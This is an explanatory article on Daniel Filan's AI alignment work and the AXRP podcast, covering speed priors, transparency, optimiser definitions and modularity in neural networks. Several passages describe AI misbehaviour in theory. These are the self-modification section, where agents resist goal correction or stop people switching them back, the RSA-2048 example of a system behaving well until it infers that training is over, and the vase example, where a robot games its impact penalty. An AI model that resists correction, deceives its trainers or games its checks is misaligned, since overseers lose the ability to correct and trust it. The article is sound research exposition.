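# Daniel Filan's alignment research, the AXRP podcast and his views on AI risk

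## Filan's career and his early papers on ideal agents

Daniel Filan researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. He also hosts AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, which he launched in December 2020. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which Filan describes on the podcast's *About* page as the risk of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential.

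Filan began publishing at the Australian National University, where he wrote two theoretical papers in 2016 with Marcus Hutter, who is best known for AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. He then took a PhD in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group founded by Stuart Russell. dblp's publication list, *Daniel Filan*, includes three papers on neural networks from 2020 and 2021, all co-written with Russell. According to METR's staff page, *Daniel Filan*, he finished the doctorate in 2024, was a Senior Research Manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and then worked on risk assessment at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR now lists him as a former member of its technical staff and does not name a later employer. He still hosts the podcast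 *AXRP* and released episode 50 on 2 August 2026.

Filan's known connection with FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, is as an interviewer. He introduced an episode with Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute as one of a series of short interviews from FAR.AI's Bay Area Alignment Workshop (Filan, 2025). FAR.AI counted 160 people at the workshop, held in Santa Cruz in October 2024 (*Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024).

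### Some basic ideas

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions made of many simple connected units called neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects another. During training, an algorithm tries the network on examples or tasks, measures how well it did, and adjusts the weights slightly so that it does a little better next time. After very many adjustments, the network may do its job well, although no programmer wrote down the steps it follows.

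A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. An agent with a utility function picks the actions it expects to lead to the highest numbers. Alignment is hard partly because the numbers may not match what the designers intended, in which case an agent that is very good at raising them will bring about outcomes the designers did not intend.

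Filan's two 2016 papers, one on prediction and the other on choice, are about ideal agents rather than neural networks. These agents exist only as definitions, and they predict and choose as well as those definitions allow.

### Predicting sequences with a speed prior

A machine that predicts the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones needs some view of which strings are likely before it sees any data. A prior over sequences provides this by giving every finite string a probability. The chance that the next bit is a 1 is then the prior probability of the string so far with a 1 added to the end, divided by the prior probability of the string so far.

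Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general prior of this kind in the 1960s. If a computer that can run any program is fed random coin flips as its program, Solomonoff's prior for a string is the probability that the output begins with that string. Any particular program of *L* bits turns up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so strings with short programs get most of the probability. This formalizes a preference for simple explanations. No algorithm can compute this prior, but in 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative, the speed prior, which also gives low probability to strings that take a long time to compute.

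It was still unclear how well Schmidhuber's speed prior predicts data, except when the data comes from a source much like the prior itself, and how long the prior takes to compute. Filan came across the subject at a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute funded. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) gave the first answers to both questions and proposed a variant of Schmidhuber's prior.

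In the variant, every program that prints the string adds 2⁻ᴸ/*t* to the string's probability, where *L* is the program's length in bits and *t* is the number of steps it takes. In Schmidhuber's original, each program adds roughly 2⁻²ᴸ/*t*, so each extra bit of length divides a program's contribution by about four instead of two. For example, Solomonoff's prior, which ignores time, gives a 10-bit program that needs a million steps about 1,000 times the weight of a 20-bit program that needs a hundred. The variant gives the 20-bit program about 10 times the weight of the 10-bit one, while Schmidhuber's prior gives the 10-bit program about 100 times the weight of the 20-bit one. The variant can still be called a speed prior, because all the strings that no program can print within *t* steps share at most 1/*t* of its probability.

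The main theorem compares a predictor that uses the variant with an informed predictor, which knows the true source of the sequence. It covers any source that is "estimable in polynomial time", meaning that some algorithm can compute the probability of a string, to within a constant factor, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length. If *E* is the informed predictor's expected total loss over *n* bits, the variant's extra loss is at most 2*D* + 2√(*ED*), where *D* grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. For a noisy source the extra loss is of order √(*n* log *n*) at worst, so the extra loss per bit shrinks towards zero. If the sequence follows a fixed rule, the informed predictor makes no mistakes, so *E* is zero and the variant's mistakes grow no faster than the logarithm of *n*. The constants in these bounds depend on the source, so the theorem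 gives no single limit on errors that holds for every sequence.

Filan and his co-authors could prove the logarithmic bound for Schmidhuber's own prior only for sequences that follow a fixed rule. With random sources, the double penalty on length adds the source's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to *D*. For coin flips, the entropy grows as fast as the sequence does, so the resulting bound is uninformative. They suspected that the stronger result is false for Schmidhuber's prior, but did not prove it false.

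Approximating Schmidhuber's prior to any chosen accuracy takes exponential time in the length of the string, and their algorithm for the variant takes doubly exponential time. They also proved that no polynomial-time method exists for either. If there were a fast approximation, it could be used to build a sequence in which each new bit is the one that the approximation rates less likely. That sequence would be quick to compute, so a predictor using the approximation should make only logarithmically many errors on it. But the predictor would get every bit wrong by construction, which is a contradiction.

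The variant has the stronger guarantee, but on sequences that are quick to compute it takes exponential time, while Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time. Filan and colleagues said that the algorithms seemed impractical. Speed priors have since received some attention in alignment research. The LessWrong post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) reviews the literature and speculates about using them to detect deception in a running system. Its author also warns that it is unclear how directly such priors, which belong to abstract models of computation, apply to neural networks.

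### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

An agent that acts in the physical world could in principle change itself, for instance by editing its source code. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would protect its goals from change, because they are more likely to be achieved if its later versions also pursue them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument and looked for cases where it fails.

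In their model the agent does two things at every step. It takes an action in the world, and it selects the utility function that it will have at the next step. It can always keep the one it has. (In a second version it selects its next policy instead, meaning its whole rule for choosing actions.) The agent adds up utility over all future steps, with later steps counting for less. Everitt and his co-authors then defined three kinds of agent, which differ only in how they do the sum:

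- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function that it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, and predicts its own later actions as if changing itself had no effect on them.
- A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

Their running example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. At each step it gets a reward between 0 and 1 for legal moves and wins, and its utility is this reward. A bug in the interface also lets the agent type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The original example has no numbers, so suppose that good play earns an average of 0.6 a step, and that each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Playing well forever is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Suppose too that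 an agent whose utility is always 1 plays carelessly, because it has no reason to prefer one move to another, and earns 0.1 a step. If the agent makes one last good move as it switches to the new utility, the total real reward is 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5.

| Agent | Value it puts on keeping its utility function | Value it puts on switching to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
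| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent switches to a new utility function because every future step scores perfectly under it. In the worst case, the agent then has nothing left to do but survive and stop anyone from switching it back, which Everitt and colleagues considered the most troublesome kind of failure. The ignorant agent has no incentive to modify itself, but it also has none to avoid doing so, and it may damage itself by accident. Their definition of self-modification includes such accidents, for example a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer.

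The central theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic sum, every policy it later adopts will choose actions exactly as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof shows step by step that an optimal agent would not adopt a policy that did worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so adopting such a policy would lower the expected total.

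The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility perfectly and knows what each self-modification would do. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on the record of past modifications. Only the agent can change its utility function, so the model leaves out a designer who changes it back. The guarantee holds only along the course of action that the agent takes, so a later policy may be bad for situations that never come up. The model deliberately lets the agent make any modification at any moment. If an agent with that much freedom does itself no harm, one with fewer options will not either.

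Bill Hibbard had already proved a similar result. His *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain would leave its utility function alone. Everitt and his co-authors dropped the requirement of a strict gain and showed that all optimal policies of a realistic agent are safe, whereas Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy is. Their result is more useful if one cannot control how an agent breaks ties.

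"Safe" here means only that the agent keeps serving its original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant the agent to learn better values over time, it may modify itself so that it stops learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out another kind of cheating. The chess agent will not rewrite its utility function, but it might tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins. The result supports Omohundro's argument under stated conditions, but it also shows why goal preservation has both benefits and drawbacks for whoever has to choose the goal.

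### Learning what people want

One way to get a better utility function is to infer it from human behaviour, which Filan worked on during his PhD. CHAI (2018) reported that he had spoken to about 30 students at a summer school that August about inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what rewards would explain a person's actions. People plan imperfectly, and a method that ignores this will draw false conclusions. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) dealt with people's habit of choosing among familiar routines instead of weighing up every step. Someone who crosses a city by taxi may never have thought of borrowing a friend's bicycle, so an AI system should not conclude that this person loves taxis. In their model, a person picks among single actions and longer routines with probability proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *Q* is the expected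 value of the choice and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best one. They first used it to infer which squares a simulated taxi driver liked to cross in a grid of 25. Without knowing the driver's routines in advance, their method gave the true answer a probability of 0.55, against less than 0.03 for the standard method. They then turned to thousands of real games of Wikispeedia, in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another, and predicted which of two articles a player was heading for. Accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%, but stayed below that of the best earlier system, which relied on hand-made features. The method also scales badly, since the number of routines that might explain a given series of actions grows exponentially.

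### Choosing mentors at MATS

At MATS, a ten-week programme that places early-career researchers ("scholars") with experienced mentors, Filan was the primary author of *MATS mentor selection*, a January 2025 post on how the programme decides which mentors, and so which research, to support. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS had room for about 80. Twelve outside advisors scored the applicants from 1 to 10, mostly within their own fields, and the median applicant had four reviews. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and picked some from between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI systems, made up 28% of applicants but only 18% of the mentors chosen. That fits the intention MATS had announced in its *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* to move away from a portfolio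 dominated by interpretability. Filan described the process as a "chain of trust" from MATS to advisors to mentors to scholars, and hoped that explaining it would let funders trust the results. One commenter objected that totals by research field gave outsiders almost nothing to check, and asked for names. MATS replied that anonymity made ratings more honest, but later named all but the two advisors who had asked to stay anonymous.

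## His argument for understanding AI systems before deploying them

Filan set out his general approach to alignment in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020). Most approaches he knew of were constructive: they start from a rough blueprint for an aligned AI system and try to make it concrete and capable. He had no blueprint of his own and did not favour anyone else's. He wanted developers to understand whatever systems they built, and hoped this understanding would lead them not to deploy the dangerous ones.

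Filan starts his argument by assuming that powerful AI will be made of parts roughly like present neural networks, with many weights.

He also supposed that training such a system would not tell its developers enough about what it would do once deployed. They can only train it on situations they can simulate, and some real situations are hard to simulate. His example was everything that might come up for the CEO of Amazon. A deployed system can also affect what it meets next, and other people may learn from its predictions or try to exploit it. Some real situations can't be simulated at all. For example, nobody has found the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, so developers can't show them to a system during training, but it might see them in the real world one day. A system with goals of its own could behave well until it saw the factors, and then take them as a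 sign that training was over.

Finally, he assumed that if developers had a simple way to check whether a system would be disastrous, they would run the check and would not deploy a system that failed it.

Filan argued that a check on an AI system must establish whether the system has the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try. The check must come before deployment, because anyone who waits for bad behaviour may see it too late. He was not mainly concerned with deliberate misuse of AI or harm from several systems interacting. He did not expect the check to settle every case. He pictured tools that would return "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", and how often they would return "don't know" was an open question.

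The argument depends heavily on the assumption about developers, which is plausible only if they can afford the check. Filan accepted this in the comments, writing that he would not be very excited about an approach whose cost was bound to be prohibitive.

### What would count as understanding

In *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, a post that CHAI announced in June 2018, Filan described the kind of understanding he wanted. He aimed for a tool that takes a trained network and produces something like pseudocode, a readable outline of the steps the network follows. Developers could then study the outline without running the network. The outline may contain large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats". These must break down into smaller steps, until each of the smallest matches a piece of the network that a person could work out with pen and paper within an hour.

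The pseudocode has to be faithful, meaning that putting all the steps back together should give the original network, or one so close that the difference is irrelevant. If the match is only close, Filan added, developers should probably deploy the reconstructed network to be safe. The pseudocode also has to make sense to people. For an image classifier with 256 layers, "apply the first 128 layers, then the other 128" is faithful but doesn't help anyone understand the network. A better outline would identify the parts that detect edges, and show how the network combines edges into floppy ears and textures, and those into a judgement about the picture. In 2023 Filan added an apology to the post for not crediting Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher whose conversations and early experiments had probably influenced it.

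He expected this to work better for planning than for perception. It is hard to explain how you recognise a laptop, but fairly easy to explain how you play Tetris once you can recognise the pieces. If developers couldn't explain some step, they would at least know where it was and what the rest of the network used it for, and could test it.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the post, doubted that the outline would be readable. He thought that training only for capability would probably produce spaghetti code, with too many interacting modules for any team to follow, and that training for readability as well might be much harder or even impossible. Filan hoped to avoid this problem with regularisation, which adds a penalty during training to favour networks with some simple, measurable property. That property would have to make networks easier to understand.

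In *Verification and Transparency* (Filan, 2019), he compared this goal with formal proof. In verification, a user states a property, for example that tiny changes to certain images never change the label a network gives them, and a program tries to prove or disprove it. Transparency gives the user something to inspect, such as source code, that makes many properties easier to establish. The user can notice something odd and check it without knowing beforehand what to ask. This helps with a new kind of AI system, whose developers may not know which property to state.

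In many programming languages, the programmer declares what type of data each function takes and returns. These declarations both let the compiler prove that certain errors can't happen and help people understand the code. One commenter pointed out that such checks reject some harmless programs. Filan agreed, and said that these methods work best when there is good reason to rule out everything they can't handle.

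### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, then also a PhD student at CHAI, wrote a long reply to the 2020 post. He thought the research was useful and wanted more people to do it, but he did not believe Filan's story about how it would prevent a catastrophe, mainly because mechanistic transparency seemed to require far too much work. In the best case, where a network divides neatly into modules, the work of understanding it grows in proportion to its size, but Shah expected it to grow faster.

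He used image classifiers to make a rough estimate of how much more it costs to understand a system than to train it. Training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years on understanding a single classifier, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much. Including data collection costs might reduce the ratio by a factor of ten. But more capable systems would be harder to understand, because people have no existing concepts for ideas that only a superhuman system has had, and because any simplified explanation leaves things out, possibly including the dangerous part.

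Filan agreed that even a hundredfold cost was probably somewhat too much. He thought later efforts would go faster, since researchers had learned what to look for, and that a better theory of how thinking works would help. He also noted that training costs grow faster than networks do. From published scaling laws, he tentatively guessed that cost rises with the 1.6th power of the number of weights, so doubling a network's size roughly triples the cost of training it. The effort needed to understand a network could then grow slightly faster than the network itself without taking a larger share of the budget. Shah found the estimate reasonable but doubted that the effort would stay within that limit. To address faulty explanations, Filan suggested retraining each module to fit the developers' account of it. He hoped the remaining errors would then make the system worse at its job instead of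 dangerous.

Shah also thought that Filan had picked too hard a problem. He quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who had written that anyone who must judge whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive has already lost, and that researchers should instead design the training so that deception does not arise. Shah listed ways to prevent a catastrophe that he found more plausible, including laws against building powerful AI, more cautious researchers, safety benchmarks, and AI systems that avoid having a large impact on the world.

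Filan saw these as compatible. He imagined that somebody would develop a theory of how to build aligned AI, roughly follow it, and then use transparency to check whether it had worked. But he did not see how transparency could help with Shah's options if it was as hard as Shah thought. Shah answered that it could help with several of them. If researchers trained a weak system to be deceptive and could show the deception in its workings, nobody could dismiss the result as a strange bug, and other researchers might become more careful. Shah also imagined a law requiring transparency above a certain amount of computing power, which would be easier to accept if research made transparency cheaper. Filan agreed with most of this but not with the point about the law, because he thought other laws would look better if transparency stayed extremely expensive.

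The exchange leaves a more modest case for the research that is easier to defend, which is that partial understanding can help other safety methods even if no developer ever reads a whole network like a program. Later research has not settled whether it can work as a filter by itself, which still depends on cost. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case for looking inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), citing deception and power-seeking among his reasons. But according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, the field's biggest bet has not lived up to initial expectations. That bet was the sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many simpler features.

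An easier check is to read the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

### From simple parts to a whole network

Understanding every part of a neural network is not enough to understand the network. Filan, in *DanielFilan's Shortform Feed*, his page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, described this as a failure of composition. A property survives composition if the whole has it whenever all the small parts do, and interpretability does not meet this test. Many neural networks are hard to understand even though they consist of two kinds of simple function. These are linear functions, which multiply their inputs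 by fixed weights and add up the results, and ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

For any given input, each ReLU in a network is either on or off, and for any one on-off pattern the network is a linear function. But *n* ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about a million for 20 ReLUs.

This raises a problem for one of Filan's replies to Shah. Filan had argued that once developers understand the first modules, they can understand the next ones in terms of those, and so on through the network. That works only if networks have modules that each do something people can describe briefly and then take for granted. His experiments on clusterability examined whether networks have such modules.

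It also raises the problem of how to tell whether an explanation of a network is any good. Jason Gross, Filan's guest on AXRP episode 40 (2025), proposes judging an explanation by what it helps people prove. Gross and his co-authors tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest number in a short list. They then wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy for a model.

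They compared the proofs by length, meaning the computation needed to carry them out, and by tightness, meaning how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real one. Either is easy to achieve alone. Running the model on every possible input gives its exact accuracy and takes no insight, but there are about 16.8 million inputs if the lists have four numbers with 64 possible values each. Stating that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work but is worthless. A proof that is both short and tight requires knowing something about how the model works, for example that it gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. A few facts about the weights can then cover many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

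The method stops scaling because of what they call structureless noise, small leftover values in the weights with no pattern that anyone has found. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a short proof can't establish that, so it has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. These allowances add up across components until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Checking the leftovers individually would fix the guarantee but make the proof long again. A poor score may therefore come from noise rather than a bad explanation. The models in the paper had only one layer, and errors can build up more in deeper networks.

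### What counts as an optimiser

A developer who could read a network would still need to know what to look for. Filan was worried about optimisers, systems that push the world towards some goal. People who train a network to get high reward might end up with one that itself optimises for something that correlated with reward in training but may not later. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018), he looked for a definition that would let someone detect optimisation from the code, without running it.

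Filan criticised a family of definitions of optimisation that included proposals by the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld. Under these definitions, a system optimises an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle cap would therefore count as an optimiser for keeping water in the bottle, since the water would evaporate or spill without it. But a cap is just a rigid object that some optimiser designed. Filan credited this example to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher.

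Yudkowsky's version avoids this problem because it doesn't count something as an optimiser if there is a simpler description of it, and "rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler. Filan therefore added the example of his liver, which is complicated. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and hardly anything else it could do would leave him with much more money, so the definition counts it as optimising his bank balance.

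One commenter suggested that the cap and the liver are at least products of an optimiser with the relevant goal. Filan replied that this would also put the Earth's crust downstream of an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns. He thought a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings. Gradient ascent, for example, is an optimisation algorithm because you can see that each step improves the objective a little.

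*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the subject of AXRP episode 4, gives a definition of this kind. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective that it explicitly represents. A chess program that compares moves meets this definition, but a bottle cap does not. The definition fits Filan's purpose better, but it does not specify what a search or an explicit objective would look like among millions of weights. It also excludes systems that steer towards a goal by learned habits rather than search, though they might be just as dangerous. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed a definition that avoided his counterexamples and let people identify optimisers by inspection.

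Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as a closed physical system, including whatever is being optimised, that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of target states, even if disturbed along the way. This handles both of Filan's cases, since spilled water does not return to a capped bottle and Filan's liver would not respond if he took a pay cut. But the definition depends on how a system behaves over time, which makes it less suited to Filan's purpose. In his 2020 post, he had asked for "structural" definitions, which people can apply using facts that are easy to get before the system runs.

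The cap and the liver meet the definition without being optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later described an optimiser that does not meet it, borrowing the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In an example in Frankfurt's style, Alice decides to shoot Bob, and does. Unknown to her, a chip in her brain would have made her shoot him if she had decided against it. She could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible. In Filan's version, he is playing Go, thinking hard and choosing good moves. The Go champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him without his knowledge, and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts to play badly. Filan's side would be more likely to win without him, so by the definition he is not optimising for a win, although he obviously is.

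Martín Soto, an alignment researcher, was not sure that the example works. He argued that if Filan wanted only for his side to win, failing to let Shin play was a flaw in his optimisation. Alternatively, perhaps Filan was optimising for something else, such as winning by himself. Soto admitted that this reasoning is hard to apply to someone who is mistaken about the situation, and Filan did not know that Shin was there. Filan thought that Flint's definition handled the case correctly.

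### A test case for limiting side effects

Another way to make optimisers less dangerous is to penalise them for changing the world more than their task requires, one of the options on Shah's list. It is difficult to measure change without rewarding absurd behaviour. Filan's *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* (2019) collects small scenarios for checking proposed penalties.

In one of them, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. A robot gets a reward for taking it off the belt. Suppose the reward is 1 point, and the robot loses 0.3 points if the vase ends up in a different state than if the robot had never acted. Doing nothing scores 0. Taking the vase off and leaving it safe scores 0.7, because the vase would otherwise have broken. The highest-scoring plan is to take the vase off, collect the point, and put it back on the belt to break.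 This scores 1, because the vase ends up as it would have without the robot.

One fix is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Taking the vase off is still penalized 0.3, but so is putting it back, because the vase would stay whole if the agent did nothing. The agent now scores 0.7 for rescuing the vase, and 0.4 if it then puts the vase back and lets it break. Scenarios like this can expose a bad penalty before anyone builds a system with it, but they can't show that a penalty is safe in general, for the same reason Filan gave for distrusting simulated training.

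### Agent foundations and the order of research

Filan's 2020 argument relied on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of agents, goals and good reasoning, to identify the dangerous structures that transparency tools should look for. Shah objected that people who inspect networks need a theory of whatever agents turn up in them, not of ideal ones. Filan replied that a theory of very good agents would be enough, since developers could discard systems that were not very good. He believed that intelligence has a fairly simple mathematical core, and pointed to probability theory, utility theory and AIXI as progress towards it. He admitted that this belief might be a bias from his early academic training in Marcus Hutter's lab.

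Filan has since written in a short post that agent foundations is "kind of underrated", because researchers who use interpretability to find out which algorithm a model implements still need to know which algorithms are good. Even with perfect pseudocode for a planning system, they would still have to work out whether its way of planning was safe. A commenter, Kaarel, added that one could replace a network with a smaller logical circuit, study it, and still be far from knowing how to make the system aligned.

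In a sketch titled "A theory of how alignment research should work", Filan wrote that thinking about theory alone had not been practical. He proposed that researchers first study real systems, probably neural networks, that show problems relevant to alignment. They can observe how these systems behave, as people already do, and look inside them, which requires better tools. He thought researchers should judge a tool by whether it helps people understand models in ways that matter, and named Gross's compact proofs as one example of such a standard. Researchers would then use the tools to develop concepts and eventually prove theorems, for example that a model will never become deceptive under certain conditions.

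Filan compared this to the history of heat, though he wasn't sure he had the history right. People first built steam engines, then found that temperature and entropy were worth tracking, then worked out thermodynamics, and only later explained it through statistical mechanics. He acknowledged that theory had sometimes come first in alignment, as with the idea that a trained network might contain a deceptive optimiser. He had spent less than an hour on the sketch, and he warned that it does not really deal with the chance that an intelligent system might work against the people who study it.

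## Measuring modules in neural networks

Filan hoped that developers could read a neural network like a program, which would be much easier if the network had modules. Programmers can understand each module of a program separately and then work out how the modules fit together. In a network without modules, developers can understand each neuron only by considering a large share of the others, and the largest networks have trillions of weights. In his PhD thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) split modularity into two requirements: the parts must be structurally separate, and each must specialize in some function.

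Filan and his co-authors first looked for structural modules in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which Filan wrote with Casper and others, extended the work to larger networks. Both papers measure clusterability, which is how well a network's neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. The measurement uses only the network's weights, so it needs no data.

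### How to score a grouping

The method first turns the network into a graph. Each neuron becomes a node, and each connection becomes an edge whose strength is the absolute value of its weight. Convolutional networks (CNNs) process images by sliding small filters across them. In these networks, each node is a channel, which is the output of one set of filters.

The n-cut then measures how much connection weight a given grouping cuts. For groups *X*₁ to *X*ₖ, the papers define it as

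n-cut(*X*₁, …, *X*ₖ) = Σᵢ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

where *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group *i*. The volume, vol(*X*ᵢ), is what you get by adding up the strengths of all the edges at each neuron in the group, so edges inside the group count twice. A low n-cut means high clusterability.

Suppose a network has inputs a1 and a2 and outputs b1 and b2, with weights of 10 from a1 to b1, 10 from a2 to b2, 1 from a2 to b1, and 0 from a1 to b2. If the groups are {a1, b1} and {a2, b2}, only the edge of weight 1 crosses between them. Each group has a volume of 21, so the n-cut is 1/21 + 1/21, or about 0.10. The grouping {a1, b2} and {a2, b1} cuts both strong edges, so its n-cut is 20/20 + 20/22, or about 1.91. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection weight that crosses between groups, which is 5% for the first grouping and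 95% for the second.

Checking every possible grouping of the neurons in a real network would take far too long, so Filan and his co-authors used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that finds a good grouping but not always the best one. It computes the matrix *I* − *D*⁻¹*A*, where *A* holds the edge strengths and *D* has each neuron's total edge strength on its diagonal, and takes the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers. The algorithm treats these numbers as coordinates and groups neurons that lie close together. In the tiny network, the first eigenvector assigns the same number to all four neurons, but the second assigns 1 to a1, 0.91 to b1, −0.91 to a2 and −1 to b2, which separates the two natural groups.

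A low n-cut might reflect only the sizes of the weights, not their arrangement. To check this, the researchers randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and computed the n-cut again. In the 2021 paper, they did this 50 times for most networks and called a network relatively clusterable if it scored lower than its shuffles. The tiny network would fail this test despite its low n-cut, because a third of all possible shuffles keep the two strong weights on separate pairs of neurons and score the same 0.10. In the other shuffles, the two strong weights share a neuron, and even the best grouping scores about 1.02.

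### How clusterable networks are

Most of the experiments used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify small images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothes (Fashion-MNIST). Filan and colleagues trained them for 20 passes through the data, then for 20 more while pruning them (removing the smallest weights) until 90% of the weights were gone. They trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. They also tried a small convolutional neural network (CNN), and a larger VGG network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table gives some of their results for 12 groups of networks, averaged over five networks per group.

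| Network and data | Training | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Pruning and dropout | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
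| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning and dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The MLPs started with n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so training made them more clusterable, and pruning made them more so. But an n-cut of 8.35 with 12 groups means that about 70% of the connection weight still runs between groups, compared with about 86% before training. The 2020 paper described its trained networks as still "rather monolithic".

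Dropout made MLPs more clusterable. This was unexpected, because a neuron that can't rely on any particular input should spread its weight over many, which would seem to make groups less distinct. L1 and L2, two common penalties on large weights, had erratic effects. MLPs trained on MNIST with L1 and pruning scored 10.06, while their shuffles averaged 2.72.

The researchers also examined six large networks that others had trained on ImageNet. Each scored lower than at least 99 of 100 versions with shuffled weights, but some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50, for example, scored 4.125, while its shuffled versions averaged 4.185. The arrangement of its weights is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it makes the network only slightly easier to divide.

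### Where the clusters come from

To find out whether training automatically produces clusters, Filan and his co-authors trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When the researchers cut the dataset to 3,000 images and trained for longer, the ten networks without dropout memorized the labels, and each was more clusterable than all of its shuffles. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning, even when the networks only memorize.

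Modules may form because different parts of a network compute different things. The researchers tested this with images that showed two digits side by side. In one version the digits were always the same, and in the other they were independent and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second task should reward a network for processing each half separately. After pruning, networks that learned it had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled versions, while networks that learned the first task had 8.92 against 9.04. With pictures of clothes, the sum task again produced a larger gap from the shuffled networks but not a lower n-cut. Another experiment went against the idea, because networks that learned both to read digits and to count vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks that learned only one task. Separate modules for each task should have made their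 n-cuts lower than either.

### Training networks to have clusters

Filan had hoped that a penalty during training could make networks easier to understand. In the 2021 paper, the researchers tried one based on the matrix used in spectral clustering. A network divides well into *k* groups if the matrix's *k*th smallest eigenvalue is low, so they penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. In small pruned MLPs, this lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51. Seven of ten networks then had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions, up from four. Accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, a loss the researchers described as small, though the number of errors rose by more than half.

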